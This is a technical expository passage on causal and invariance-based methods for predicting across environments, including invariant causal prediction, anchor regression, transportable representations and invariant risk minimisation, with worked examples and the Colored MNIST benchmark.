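An encoder can make the features' distributions equal across environments while reversing their relation to the label, so some researchers instead looked for a relation that stays the same. When the inputs are named variables, such as a patient's age or the activity of a gene, one can search for a set of them that predicts the target in the same way in every environment. The target's direct causes should form such a set as long as the mechanism that produces the target stays fixed.

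### Autonomous relations

Economists discussed the idea long before machine-learning researchers did. In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo gave the example of measuring how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. The relation may be very accurate on a flat, dry road, but it can break down as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still describe each part, whatever happens to the others. Haavelmo called a relation more *autonomous* if it would hold under more changes in the rest of the system.

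He distinguished autonomy from persistence. A relation with little autonomy may hold for years simply because nothing it depends on has changed. He also thought that economists could not find the autonomous relations by calculation and had to rely on intuition and knowledge of the facts. Data from several environments can replace some of this knowledge, because they include changes under which the less autonomous relations broke down.

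*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses a related assumption, the *independence of mechanisms*. Under this assumption, if C causes E, the mechanism P(E|C) contains no information about the distribution of the cause, P(C), and a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In the paper's example, genetic sequences differ between species, but the cell machinery that splices them has probably changed little in evolution, so a model of that machinery might transfer from one species to another.

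The principle is informal. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) describes one formal version, in which the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of P(C) and P(E|C). No algorithm can compute the length of a shortest description in general, so researchers usually assume independence or test some consequence of it.

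### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Under this assumption, if the input causes the target, P(Y|X) is a mechanism and should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes, which is called covariate shift. If the target causes the input, the mechanism is P(X|Y). Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The way people write each digit should then stay the same, but P(Y|X) changes with how often each digit appears.

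Suppose a disease gives 80% of patients a cough, and 10% of healthy people also cough. If 1% of the population is ill, someone with a cough has a 7.5% chance of having the disease. If 10% are ill, the chance is 47%. The disease still produces coughs in the same way, but a predictor trained in the first population would greatly underestimate the risk in the second. A modeller who knows the new frequency of the disease can correct the prediction with Bayes' rule, without any new labelled patients.

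The causal direction also affects whether unlabelled data are useful. When X causes Y, more examples of X improve the estimate of P(X), which by assumption contains no information about P(Y|X). When Y causes X, P(X) depends on both P(Y) and P(X|Y), so more examples of X may help predict Y. For instance, images of digits form clusters, and each cluster tends to contain one digit. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore predicted that *semi-supervised learning*, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together, would help only when Y causes X. They found support for this in results from three earlier studies. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language tasks.

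However, *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) notes that unlabelled causes can help if the modeller also has unlabelled measurements of an effect of Y. Even when P(Y|X) is fixed, the best rule to learn from limited data may depend on where the inputs lie. For example, a simple curve may fit well over the range of the training inputs but badly over the range of the new ones.

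### Testing every subset of the inputs

Many tables mix causes and effects. A patient's record may contain exposures that led to a disease and symptoms that followed from it, and the modeller may not know which are which. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the differences between environments to find out. Their procedure, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), has a fast version that works as follows:

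1. Choose a subset S of the input variables, beginning with the empty set.
2. Fit one linear regression of Y on the variables in S, using the pooled data, and compute the residuals (the actual values minus the predicted ones).
3. Compare the residuals in each environment with those in all the others, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. Reject S if the differences are too large to be chance at a significance level α, such as 5%, after a correction for the number of comparisons.
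4. Do the same for every other subset, and keep the subsets that pass.
5. Report the variables that appear in every accepted subset.

A slower version fits the regression to all environments but one and tests how well it predicts the one left out. In either version, if the accepted subsets were {age, dose}, {age, weight} and {age, dose, weight}, the answer would be age, the only variable in all three. Dose may also be a cause, but {age, weight} can explain the data without it.

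Let S* be the set of true direct causes. The guarantee is that

P(every reported variable is in S*) ≥ 1 − α

The test accepts S* with a probability of at least 1 − α. When it does, S* is one of the sets being intersected, so the answer contains only variables in S*. The procedure needs no correction for the number of subsets, which may be thousands, because mistakes about the others don't affect this argument, and wrongly accepting one can only make the answer smaller.

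ICP often finds no causes. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and ICP returns it. More environments rule out more subsets and can reveal more of the causes. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can find all the causes, given enough data from a linear model with normal noise, if the environments include a separate intervention on every variable other than Y. Each intervention must also change the average or the variance of its variable. For some causal structures, one intervention on the right cause is enough. An intervention on an effect of Y can only rule out that effect.

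### What the guarantee assumes

The target Y must be the same linear function of its causes in every environment, plus noise that is independent of those causes and has the same distribution everywhere. No environment may therefore involve an intervention on Y itself. The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and its observed causes. The modeller doesn't have to know which variables changed between environments, or how.

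The modeller can create environments by splitting one dataset, provided the split doesn't depend on Y or on anything Y influences. Splitting patients by whether they later went to hospital would break this rule, because the split would change the relation between the disease and its causes.

If an environment intervenes on the target, S* may fail the test. Often every other subset fails too, and the method returns no variables, which is uninformative but not false. But another subset may pass by accident. When the modeller suspects that at most V environments affected the target directly, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a subset if its relation to Y is stable in all but at most V environments. The modeller must then test many combinations of environments as well as of variables.

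### Genes and college degrees

Peters and colleagues tried ICP on the activity of 6,170 genes in yeast. One environment had 160 samples of unaltered yeast, and the other had samples from 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. When ICP predicted that gene A influences gene B, they checked the prediction on the strain lacking A, which they had left out of the training data. They counted the prediction as correct if deleting A moved B's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range.

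ICP produced eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guesses would be correct 9.2% of the time, and none of the four alternative methods got more than two of its top eight pairs right. But eight pairs are few, and the result depended on a strict check of how well the model fitted. With a looser check, nine of ICP's 21 pairs were correct.

In simulations where the true causes were known, ICP kept its rate of false answers at the intended 5%, while every other method's rate reached at least 40% in some settings. ICP was the best method for finding the complete set of causes in 23 of 100 settings, and a method that exploits non-normal noise was the best in 54.

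This caution can leave very few variables, as Peters and colleagues found with data on 4,739 American school pupils. The target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college, and tested all 8,192 subsets of 13 variables. ICP accepted 1,565 of them. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had a clear effect across all the accepted subsets.

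### A cause, a target and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues use a three-variable example to show what can go wrong, both with ordinary regression and with ICP:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise is normal with mean zero. The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂.

A regression of Y on X₁ alone has the coefficient Cov(X₁, Y) / Var(X₁) = σ²/σ² = 1 in both environments. For the regression on both variables, one can treat X₁ and X₂ as two noisy readings of Y. The first is off by Y's own noise, with variance σ², and the second by noise with variance 1. The best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

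weight of X₁ = (1/σ²) / (1/σ² + 1) = 1/(σ² + 1)

weight of X₂ = 1 / (1/σ² + 1) = σ²/(σ² + 1)

The weights are 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. The table compares the mean squared error of the causal rule, which predicts Y = X₁, with that of the best rule from the first environment.

| Condition | Causal rule: X₁ | Both inputs: (X₁ + 10X₂)/11 |
|---|---|---|
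| σ² = 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| σ² = 20 | 20 | 0.99 |
| σ² = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| σ² = 10, X₂ set to 0 | 10 | 18.3 |
| σ² = 10, X₂ set to 1,000,000 | 10 | about 830 billion |

In training, the rule with both inputs is far more accurate, and it loses almost no accuracy when moved from the first environment to the second. Only the small change in the coefficients suggests that the relation might break. If someone then sets X₂ to a value c, X₂ no longer contains any information about Y, but the rule still adds 10c/11 to its prediction, so its error grows without limit as c does. The same happens to any linear rule that gives X₂ a nonzero weight, so the causal rule is the only linear one with a finite worst-case error.

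ICP can't find this rule. The residuals from the regression on X₁ are Y's own noise, whose variance doubles between the environments. With enough data, the test rejects every subset, including {X₁}, so ICP returns no variables. The result can be worse with moderate samples. A pooled regression on X₂ leaves residual variances of about 0.96 and 0.98 in the two environments, and a regression on both inputs leaves 0.92 and 0.96. With 500 examples from each environment, an F-test would usually miss these differences but easily detect the doubling for X₁. ICP would then accept {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}, and report X₂ as a cause of Y, though it is an effect.

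This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because a change in Y's noise is an intervention on the target. For a given X₁, Y has the same average in both environments but a different spread, so X₁ is not strictly equipredictive. In invariant risk minimisation, Arjovsky and colleagues drop the requirement of equal spread.

### Pixels, large tables and curved relations

Arjovsky and colleagues also object that ICP needs variables that could plausibly be causes. No fixed set of pixels causes the label "cow", because the animal can appear anywhere in the picture. The search is also slow with many variables, because each additional one doubles the number of subsets, and 30 variables give about a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets, or first selecting a few promising variables with an ordinary regression. In the yeast study they did both, keeping ten candidates for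 each gene and testing subsets of up to three. If the first selection can miss a cause with probability α, the chance of a false answer rises to as much as 2α.

Linearity is easier to relax. The direct causes of Y also pass a nonlinear version of the test, which checks whether P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment. If Y is a nonlinear function of its causes plus noise, one can fit a flexible regression to the pooled data and compare the residuals as before. Otherwise, one can test directly whether Y is independent of E given X_S. Hidden common causes are harder to handle because ordinary regression then no longer gives the causal coefficients. Peters and colleagues propose a grid search over possible coefficients, but the computation required again grows exponentially with the number of variables.

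### When the causal predictor is the safest

ICP intersects the accepted subsets to avoid naming false causes. Someone who only wants good predictions can instead choose the invariant model that predicts best, as Rojas-Carulla and co-authors do in work on transfer learning described in *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018). This model may include variables that ICP would leave out, and they needn't be causes.

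The same work contains a theorem on when the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error. In a linear causal model, they do so if the possible environments include every intervention on the inputs and none on Y. The reason is visible in the error of a linear rule with coefficients b. If the causal coefficients are b*, the error is

Y − b·X = (b* − b)·X + noise in Y

An intervention can make X as large as one likes, so the error has no upper limit unless b = b*.

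Koyama and Yamaguchi's theorem on equipredictive features is more general and isn't stated in terms of causes. Their *controllability condition* specifies how varied the environments must be. Each possible environment e needs a counterpart in which Φ and Y behave as they do in e, but the rest of the input adds no information about Y beyond what Φ provides. In their example, e produces a photograph of a dog on grass. The counterpart is a studio with the same light and wind, where the dog stands in front of a green screen.

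The predictor based on Φ has the same risk in e and in e's counterpart, and no other predictor has a lower risk in the counterpart. Every other predictor therefore has a risk in the counterpart at least as high as the risk of the predictor based on Φ in e. Since this is true for every e, no other predictor can have a lower worst-case risk. In the three-variable example, the counterpart is an environment that fixes X₂ at a constant. If nobody could ever intervene on X₂ and its noise never changed, there would be no such counterpart, and ignoring X₂ would discard useful information.

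*Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (Tople, Sharma and Nori, 2020) also favours causal predictors. Tople and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a model's error can rise in a new environment, and show that the worst case of this bound is no higher for a model that uses only the causes of Y than for one that uses all the inputs. Comparing bounds doesn't show that the causal model has the lower error in any particular hospital. They acknowledge that a model may need effects of Y, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. Such a model relies on nobody intervening on the symptoms, for example by giving patients a drug that suppresses coughs.

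### Invariant relations that run against causation

*Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) describes a case where a stable relation is useful for predicting a cause from its effects. A disease causes some symptoms in the same way everywhere, while others, such as coughing, also vary with the season. If the disease is equally common in all environments, the stable symptoms have a fixed relation to it. A predictor that used only recorded causes could only predict the disease's average frequency, because no causes are recorded in this example.

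They also identify a case in which ordinary training may be enough. The severity of an illness affects both how long a patient stays in hospital and whether the patient is readmitted. The relation between length of stay and readmission may differ between hospitals, but length of stay adds no information about readmission once severity is known. With enough data, a model trained in the ordinary way therefore gains no accuracy from using it. In the three-variable example, X₂ does add information about Y, so ordinary training gives it a large weight.

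### Anchor regression for limited shifts

Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that protection against unlimited interventions is usually excessive. Their method, *anchor regression*, uses a variable A that none of the other variables in the model influences, such as an indicator of the environment. It divides each residual into the part that A predicts linearly and the remainder, and minimises

average (remainder)² + γ · average (part predicted by A)²

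When A indicates the environment, the predicted part is the average residual in that environment. A large γ therefore penalises rules whose predictions are too high on average in one hospital and too low in another. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches the *instrumental variables* estimate, which uses only the variation that comes from A. This estimate equals the causal coefficients if A affects Y only through the inputs and is unrelated to hidden causes.

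Their main theorem gives γ a concrete meaning. In a linear model, the penalised loss equals the worst mean squared error over shifts in the directions in which A moved the training data, up to √γ times the strength seen there. They illustrate it with a hidden variable H that affects both X and Y:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The residual of a rule that predicts bX is

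(1 − b)·A + (3 − b)·H + (1 − b)·(noise in X) + noise in Y

so the loss is γ(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1. It is lowest at b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). The table shows the mean squared error when a constant shift replaces A.

| Rule | Coefficient b | No shift | Shift of 2.24 (√5) | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
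| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal rule has the same error under every shift, but the anchor rule has lower error until the shift reaches about 3.5. Choosing γ therefore means guessing how much larger future shifts will be than those in the training data.

The direction of the shift also matters. If H shifts by t instead, the causal rule has an error of 5 + 4t², and ordinary least squares has an error of about 3.22 + 1.78t². The causal rule is worse at every value of t because H affects Y directly, and least squares partly corrects for this through X. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same ordering in a similar example. Anchor regression can protect against such shifts if A influenced H in the training data. In that case it can't recover the causal coefficient, but its guarantee about prediction still holds.

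### Relations that can be computed for a new environment

An invariant predictor needs a relation that is the same in every environment. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use a weaker requirement in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*. They draw a *selection diagram*, a causal graph that marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between two environments. They call a representation Φ(X) *transportable* if the diagram and the data from the training environments together determine the average of Y given Φ(X) in the new environment, even if that average differs from the one in every training environment.

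In the three-variable example, suppose that the noise in Y has variance 10 in hospital A and 20 in hospital B, and that the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in A and 5 in B. The best weights for X₁ and X₂ are then 1/11 and 10/11 in A, and 1/5 and 4/5 in B. If a modeller knows that a new hospital shares A's mechanism for Y and B's mechanism for X₂, they can calculate its best weights from those two mechanisms. The weights are 1/3 and 2/3, which differ from those of both training hospitals. A modeller who searched for invariant relations instead would discard X₂ and lose most of the accuracy.

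Using only causes is not sufficient either. In one of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's examples, several yes-or-no inputs all cause the label, and only the distribution of the inputs changes between environments. The representation is a count of the inputs that are "yes". Suppose there are two inputs, and the chance of a positive label is 20% if only the first is "yes" and 60% if only the second is. When the count is one, the chance of a positive label can lie anywhere between 20% and 60%, depending on how common each of these two cases is in the new environment. The count depends only on causes, but its relation to the label can change between environments, and the new relation cannot be computed from the training data.

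Jalaldoust and Bareinboim conclude that a modeller should not automatically keep causal features or discard spurious ones. But to use their method, the modeller has to know which mechanisms the new environment shares with the old ones. They prove that, without a causal graph, the appropriate test is whether the relation between the representation and the label is the same in all the training environments.

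## Training one classifier to be optimal everywhere

A modeller without a causal graph can still check whether a representation has the same relation to the label in every training environment. Invariant causal prediction applies this check to subsets of named variables. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds the check into training so that a network can learn features that pass it.

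### Pixels and shuffled data

The first motivation is the problem with pixels that also limits invariant causal prediction. Causation happens among the objects in front of the camera, and the pixels record a scrambled version of them, so a method for images has to recover useful features before it can test which ones are stable. Some stable laws also have no obvious causal direction. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature in every laboratory without specifying which of them causes the others. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for invariance directly, without requiring a causal graph.

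The second motivation is that shuffling data, which is standard practice, destroys the evidence of which patterns are stable. The handwritten digits in MNIST come from an older collection, for which different writers supplied digits under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled these so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This makes the test fairer by the usual standard, but nobody can use the shuffled data to find out which patterns hold across writers.

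A training method that keeps the environments separate can still learn a spurious feature if it uses only the size of the errors. One such method minimises the largest training error instead of the average. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard mathematical conditions, a solution to this problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. In the earlier linear example, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the noise variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Every weighting of these two environments gives X₂ a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21, so minimising the largest error still leaves the model using the spurious feature X₂.

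### The two-level problem

IRM looks for a representation Φ and a classifier w that solve this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower risk than w

The problem has two levels. The outer level minimises the total training error over Φ and w. The inner level requires w to be among the best classifiers for Φ in each environment separately. In the earlier table of cow and camel photographs, the outline meets this requirement, but the background does not, because each country needs its own classifier.

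The condition has a simple meaning for the two most common losses. With squared error, the best prediction at a feature value h is the average of Y among the examples with that value. One classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments only if

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in both, for every h that occurs in both

With the cross-entropy loss, which is standard in classification, the same must hold for the class probabilities. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the four researchers who proposed IRM, writes this as the independence of Y and E given Φ(X), provided that w can be any function. This independence is the definition of equipredictive features.

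The condition is weaker for numerical targets because only the averages have to agree. X₁ therefore satisfies it in the linear example, although invariant causal prediction rejects X₁.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Solving the two-level problem directly would mean training a separate classifier to completion in every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it in several steps with a single loss, called IRMv1. They first turn the constraint into a penalty:

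Σₑ [ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ]

D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much this counts relative to the error.

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment. The linear example shows why this works badly. Let Φ output X₁ and c·X₂, where c controls how much of X₂ gets through, and let w be (1, 0), so that the prediction is X₁ whatever the value of c. When σ² is 10, the best classifier on these features has weights 1/11 and 10/(11c), so the squared distance is

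D = (10/11)² + (10/(11c))²

The penalty D is 1.65 at c = 1 and 83 at c = 0.1. At c = 0 the second feature vanishes, (1, 0) becomes optimal, and D drops to 0. The desired solution is therefore a single point surrounded by very high values. Because D falls as c grows, gradient descent would move away from that point and let more of X₂ through the network. Arjovsky and colleagues write that D approaches zero for large c. With this variance the limit is 0.83, but D still falls as c grows.

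The trouble comes from a division. To compute the best weights, least squares divides by the size of the features, and the result explodes as a feature shrinks. The remedy is to use the equations that the best weights satisfy, without solving them. A linear classifier minimises the squared error exactly when its errors are uncorrelated with every feature:

E[ Φ(X) · (Y − w·Φ(X)) ] = 0

These are the *normal equations*. The new penalty is the squared length of their left-hand side. In the example, the error Y − X₁ is uncorrelated with X₁, and its average product with c·X₂ is cσ². The penalty is therefore 100c² in the first environment and 400c² in the second. Both penalties vary smoothly with c and fall to zero at c = 0.

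### Why the classifier can be the number 1

Training could push this penalty towards zero without making anything more invariant, simply by shrinking the features and enlarging the classifier's weights. If the network multiplies all its features by 0.01 and the classifier multiplies its weights by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000.

Fixing w closes the loophole. It doesn't limit the predictions, because the network can compensate for any invertible change to the classifier by changing the features. A convenient choice of w is (1, 0, …, 0), which keeps the first feature and ignores the rest. The first feature is then the whole prediction f(X), so Φ needs only one output and w can be the number 1.

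Arjovsky and colleagues prove that even such a trivial classifier can serve as a test when predictors are linear and losses are convex. A linear rule f can be split into a representation and a classifier w that is optimal on it in every environment if and only if multiplying f by a constant can't lower its risk in any of them. One direction is immediate, because rescaling an optimal w can't lower the risk.

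For the converse, suppose that rescaling never helps. Then in each environment the gradient of the risk, the direction in which the risk rises fastest, is at right angles to f. A representation can therefore keep f and discard all these gradient directions. With that representation, no change to the classifier would lower the risk in any environment.

The final loss uses the derivative of the risk with respect to this rescaling:

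Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ · ( d/dw Rᵉ(w·f), evaluated at w = 1 )² ]

For squared error, the derivative is 2·E[f(X)·(f(X) − Y)]. Its square is four times the normal-equation penalty, and λ can absorb the factor of four. The squared derivative also works as a penalty for other losses. In two-class problems, f(X) is usually a score that a fixed formula turns into a probability, and multiplying the score by a number above 1 makes every prediction more confident. The derivative is then zero if the model can't improve in that environment by making all its predictions more confident or all of them less confident.

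Each training step uses a small random batch of examples. Squaring the derivative from one batch would overestimate the penalty, because random errors don't cancel once squared. Arjovsky and colleagues instead compute the derivative on two separate batches from the same environment and multiply the results, which gives the right value on average.

### The penalty on the linear example

The table applies IRMv1 to four rules for the linear example. The third is the ordinary regression on the pooled data.

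| Rule | Risk (σ² = 10) | Risk (σ² = 20) | Penalty in each environment | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 + 8λ |
| (X₁ + 15X₂)/16 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.88 + 0.69λ |
| Always 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

For the rule that predicts X₂, the error is the noise that separates X₂ from Y, which has variance 1. The average of X₂·(X₂ − Y) is also 1, so the derivative is 2 and the penalty is 4. Summed over the two environments, the IRMv1 loss is 2 + 8λ for X₂ and 30 for X₁, so X₁ has the lower loss only if λ exceeds 3.5. For X₁ to have a lower loss than the pooled regression, λ must exceed about 41. The pooled regression is a compromise between the best rules for the two environments, so rescaling it helps very little in either, and its penalty is small.

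Only two linear rules have zero penalty in both environments. For a rule f = aX₁ + bX₂, the average product of the prediction and its error is

E[f·(Y − f)] = σ² · [ (a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b) ] − b²

This has to be zero for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the square bracket must be zero, and then b must be zero too. That leaves a(1 − a) = 0, so a is either 0 or 1. The rule is either X₁ or the constant 0, and X₁ has half the total risk of the constant. Each environment's equation is an ellipse in the plane of a and b, and the ellipses meet at these two points. With more inputs, the solutions can form several separate pieces, one of which always contains the zero predictor. The problem isn't convex, so the result of training can depend on where it starts.

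IRMv1 gives the rule X₁ exactly only as λ goes to infinity. The penalty is a square, so it is flat where it equals zero, while putting a little weight on X₂ lowers the risk. The best rule for any finite λ therefore uses X₂. At λ = 1,000 it is about 0.92·X₁ + 0.23·X₂, and at λ = 100,000 the weight on X₂ is still about 0.055. Such a rule is much safer than the pooled regression under moderate changes, but its error is unbounded if someone can set X₂ to any value.

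The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues printed multiplies the error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to setting λ = 100,000. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction whose author struggled to stabilise training, reports that Arjovsky and colleagues' full code applies no penalty for the first iterations, then jumps to a high penalty weight. Training therefore begins as ERM, and the penalty acts on a network that can already predict.

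### What a linear check can miss

IRMv1 only checks whether another linear classifier on the features could do better, which is a weaker condition than the original problem's. Suppose that a representation outputs 0 for every input. Every linear classifier without a constant term then predicts 0, so none does better than another and the penalty is zero. But if the average of Y isn't zero, a classifier with a constant term would do better, and the best constant could differ between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the error term to rule out such cases, but they leave open whether other non-invariant predictors could have both low error and a low penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* later traced failures of IRM to this difference between the linear version and the full one.

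In his thesis, Arjovsky explains why extending the penalty to nonlinear classifiers is hard. With a linear classifier and a standard loss, the risk is a convex function of the weights, so a zero derivative means the classifier is optimal. With a nonlinear classifier, the derivative can also be zero at points far from optimal.

A model can also be too simple to capture an invariant relationship. If Y = X² and X is normal with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments, the best linear rule without a constant term predicts 0 in every environment. X determines Y completely, but a linear model gains nothing from using it. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore expect IRM to work best with flexible models, and suggest lowering λ when the model is limited, which brings training closer to ERM.

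### How many environments are enough

IRM enforces invariance in the training environments, but the aim is low error in new ones. Arjovsky divides the argument into two parts, the easier of which assumes that the features are nearly invariant in every environment. Suppose the class probabilities at any given feature value differ by at most δ between any two environments, the average training loss at each feature value is at most ε, and no single loss exceeds C. Then the average loss in any environment is at most ε + Cδ. If the loss counts mistakes, C is 1, so a training error of at most 10% at every feature value and probabilities that shift by at most 5 percentage points guarantee an error of at most 15% in a new environment.

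The harder part is to show that invariance in the training environments extends to all the others. Arjovsky and colleagues prove this for linear models in which

Y = γ·Z₁ + noise

X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

Z₁ contains the hidden variables with a stable relation to Y, and the noise is independent of them and has mean zero. Z₂ contains the other hidden variables, such as effects of Y, and may be correlated with Z₁ and the noise in any way. The modeller sees only X, a list of d numbers produced by mixing Z₁ and Z₂ with a fixed matrix S. It must be possible to recover Z₁ from X with a linear operation.

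Let Φ be a matrix of rank r, which means that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. The theorem states that if one classifier on Φ is optimal in every training environment, the resulting predictor is invariant in all environments, provided that the training environments are varied enough and number more than

d − r + d/r

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that one classifier on Φ is optimal in all the training environments, but the resulting rule is not the true rule γ·Z₁. In each environment, the normal equations yield a vector that Φ must map to zero. If Φ has rank r, it maps only d − r independent directions to zero. The condition on variety, called *linear general position*, requires the vectors from the different environments to span more than d − r directions, so Φ can't map them all to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, with enough environments, almost every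 choice of input covariances satisfies this condition. Two random halves of one dataset don't satisfy it, because they have the same distribution.

Unlike the corresponding result for invariant causal prediction, the theorem doesn't assume that the data are normal, that the inputs are the variables in a causal graph, or that the environments come from particular kinds of intervention. But it can require many environments, though fewer when the representation keeps more information. With 1,000 inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 1,090 environments, and one of rank 500 needs more than 502. In the linear example, d is 2 and r is 1, so the theorem requires more than three environments, although the calculation above shows that two are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic.

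Their first experiment also used only three environments, whereas the theorem would require more than 12 even for a representation of rank 10. They extended the linear example to ten causes and ten effects of Y, drew 1,000 samples from each environment, and used one environment to choose λ. In some versions, a hidden variable influenced everything or a matrix scrambled the inputs. IRMv1 still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and its error was usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most variables, so it gave the effects little weight but also missed the causes.

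Arjovsky gives a similar count for nonlinear models. About q/p environments are enough for a model with q parameters and p features, so about 10,000 would be enough for a network with a million parameters and 100 features. This theorem also assumes that the environments are varied enough. That assumption usually holds in the linear case, but he could not prove that it usually holds in the nonlinear case. He calls the result mostly illustrative.

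He needs far fewer environments for one family of problems. A hidden cause determines a yes-or-no label, apart from random flips at a fixed rate. The label determines a yes-or-no effect, with flips at a rate that differs between environments. The input scrambles the cause and the effect, but both can be recovered from it. For almost every pair of flip rates, two environments are enough. Any representation with the same class probabilities in both environments must discard the effect, and the most accurate such representation recovers the cause. The theorem requires the class probabilities to match exactly, which is stronger than requiring a zero IRMv1 penalty.

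### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM belongs to this family. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label to a colour code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
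4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The digit's shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A learner that minimises the training error can be expected to rely on colour, and the only sign of danger is that colour's accuracy differs between the training environments. The design needs the label noise because, without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM could minimise the training error by relying on shape.

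Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The ERM network did far worse than chance in the test because it had learned to predict from colour. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is also above the 85% that the best rule based on shape and colour can reach on the pooled data, so it must have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. The IRMv1 network scored nearly 17 points lower than the ERM network in training but almost 50 points higher in the test. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of the greyscale network, which couldn't use colour.

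The IRMv1 network was not fully invariant. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the actual frequency of label 1 against the network's score, the curves for the environments were much closer together than with ERM, but they separated at very high and very low scores. They suspect this is because few images receive such scores, which makes small differences between environments hard to measure.

The design also shows why λ has to be large. A model that uses only colour can learn to predict with 85% confidence, which is its average accuracy across the two environments. It is then slightly overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other, so its penalty is only 0.0075 in each. With the cross-entropy loss, a model that uses only shape has a lower IRMv1 objective than this colour-only model when λ exceeds about 19. It has a lower objective than the best pooled model that uses both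 shape and colour when λ exceeds about 62.

Arjovsky and colleagues remark that matching features within each class could in principle do as well as IRM on this task, so IRM's success does not show that only IRM can solve such problems. The shape has the same distribution within each class in every environment, which makes it conditionally invariant. Because the labels are also equally frequent everywhere, the shape is equipredictive too. The colour is neither, because 80% of the images with label 1 are red in one training environment and 90% in the other. Matching features within each class would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

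Matching the overall distributions would not remove the colour, because about half of the images are red in every environment. The colour alone is an almost perfectly invariant representation, like the background in the table of cows and camels. Colored MNIST can therefore distinguish equipredictive features from invariant representations, but not from conditionally invariant ones.

### The same design with text

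Lopez-Paz concedes that there was limited evidence that IRM improves on ERM. He argues that a label provides only a few bits of information about each example, which leaves many mechanisms consistent with the data. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) examined when IRM does help by adapting the design of Colored MNIST to text. They flipped 20% of the labels and inserted an artificial word in place of the colour. The word matched the label 70% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, and never in the test. Both methods trained only a linear last layer on features from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that they left unchanged.

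| Task | ERM, test | IRMv1, test |
|---|---|---|
| Is a book review helpful? | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| What is a news article about? | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Is a film a thriller or a romance? | 14.7% | 72.8% |

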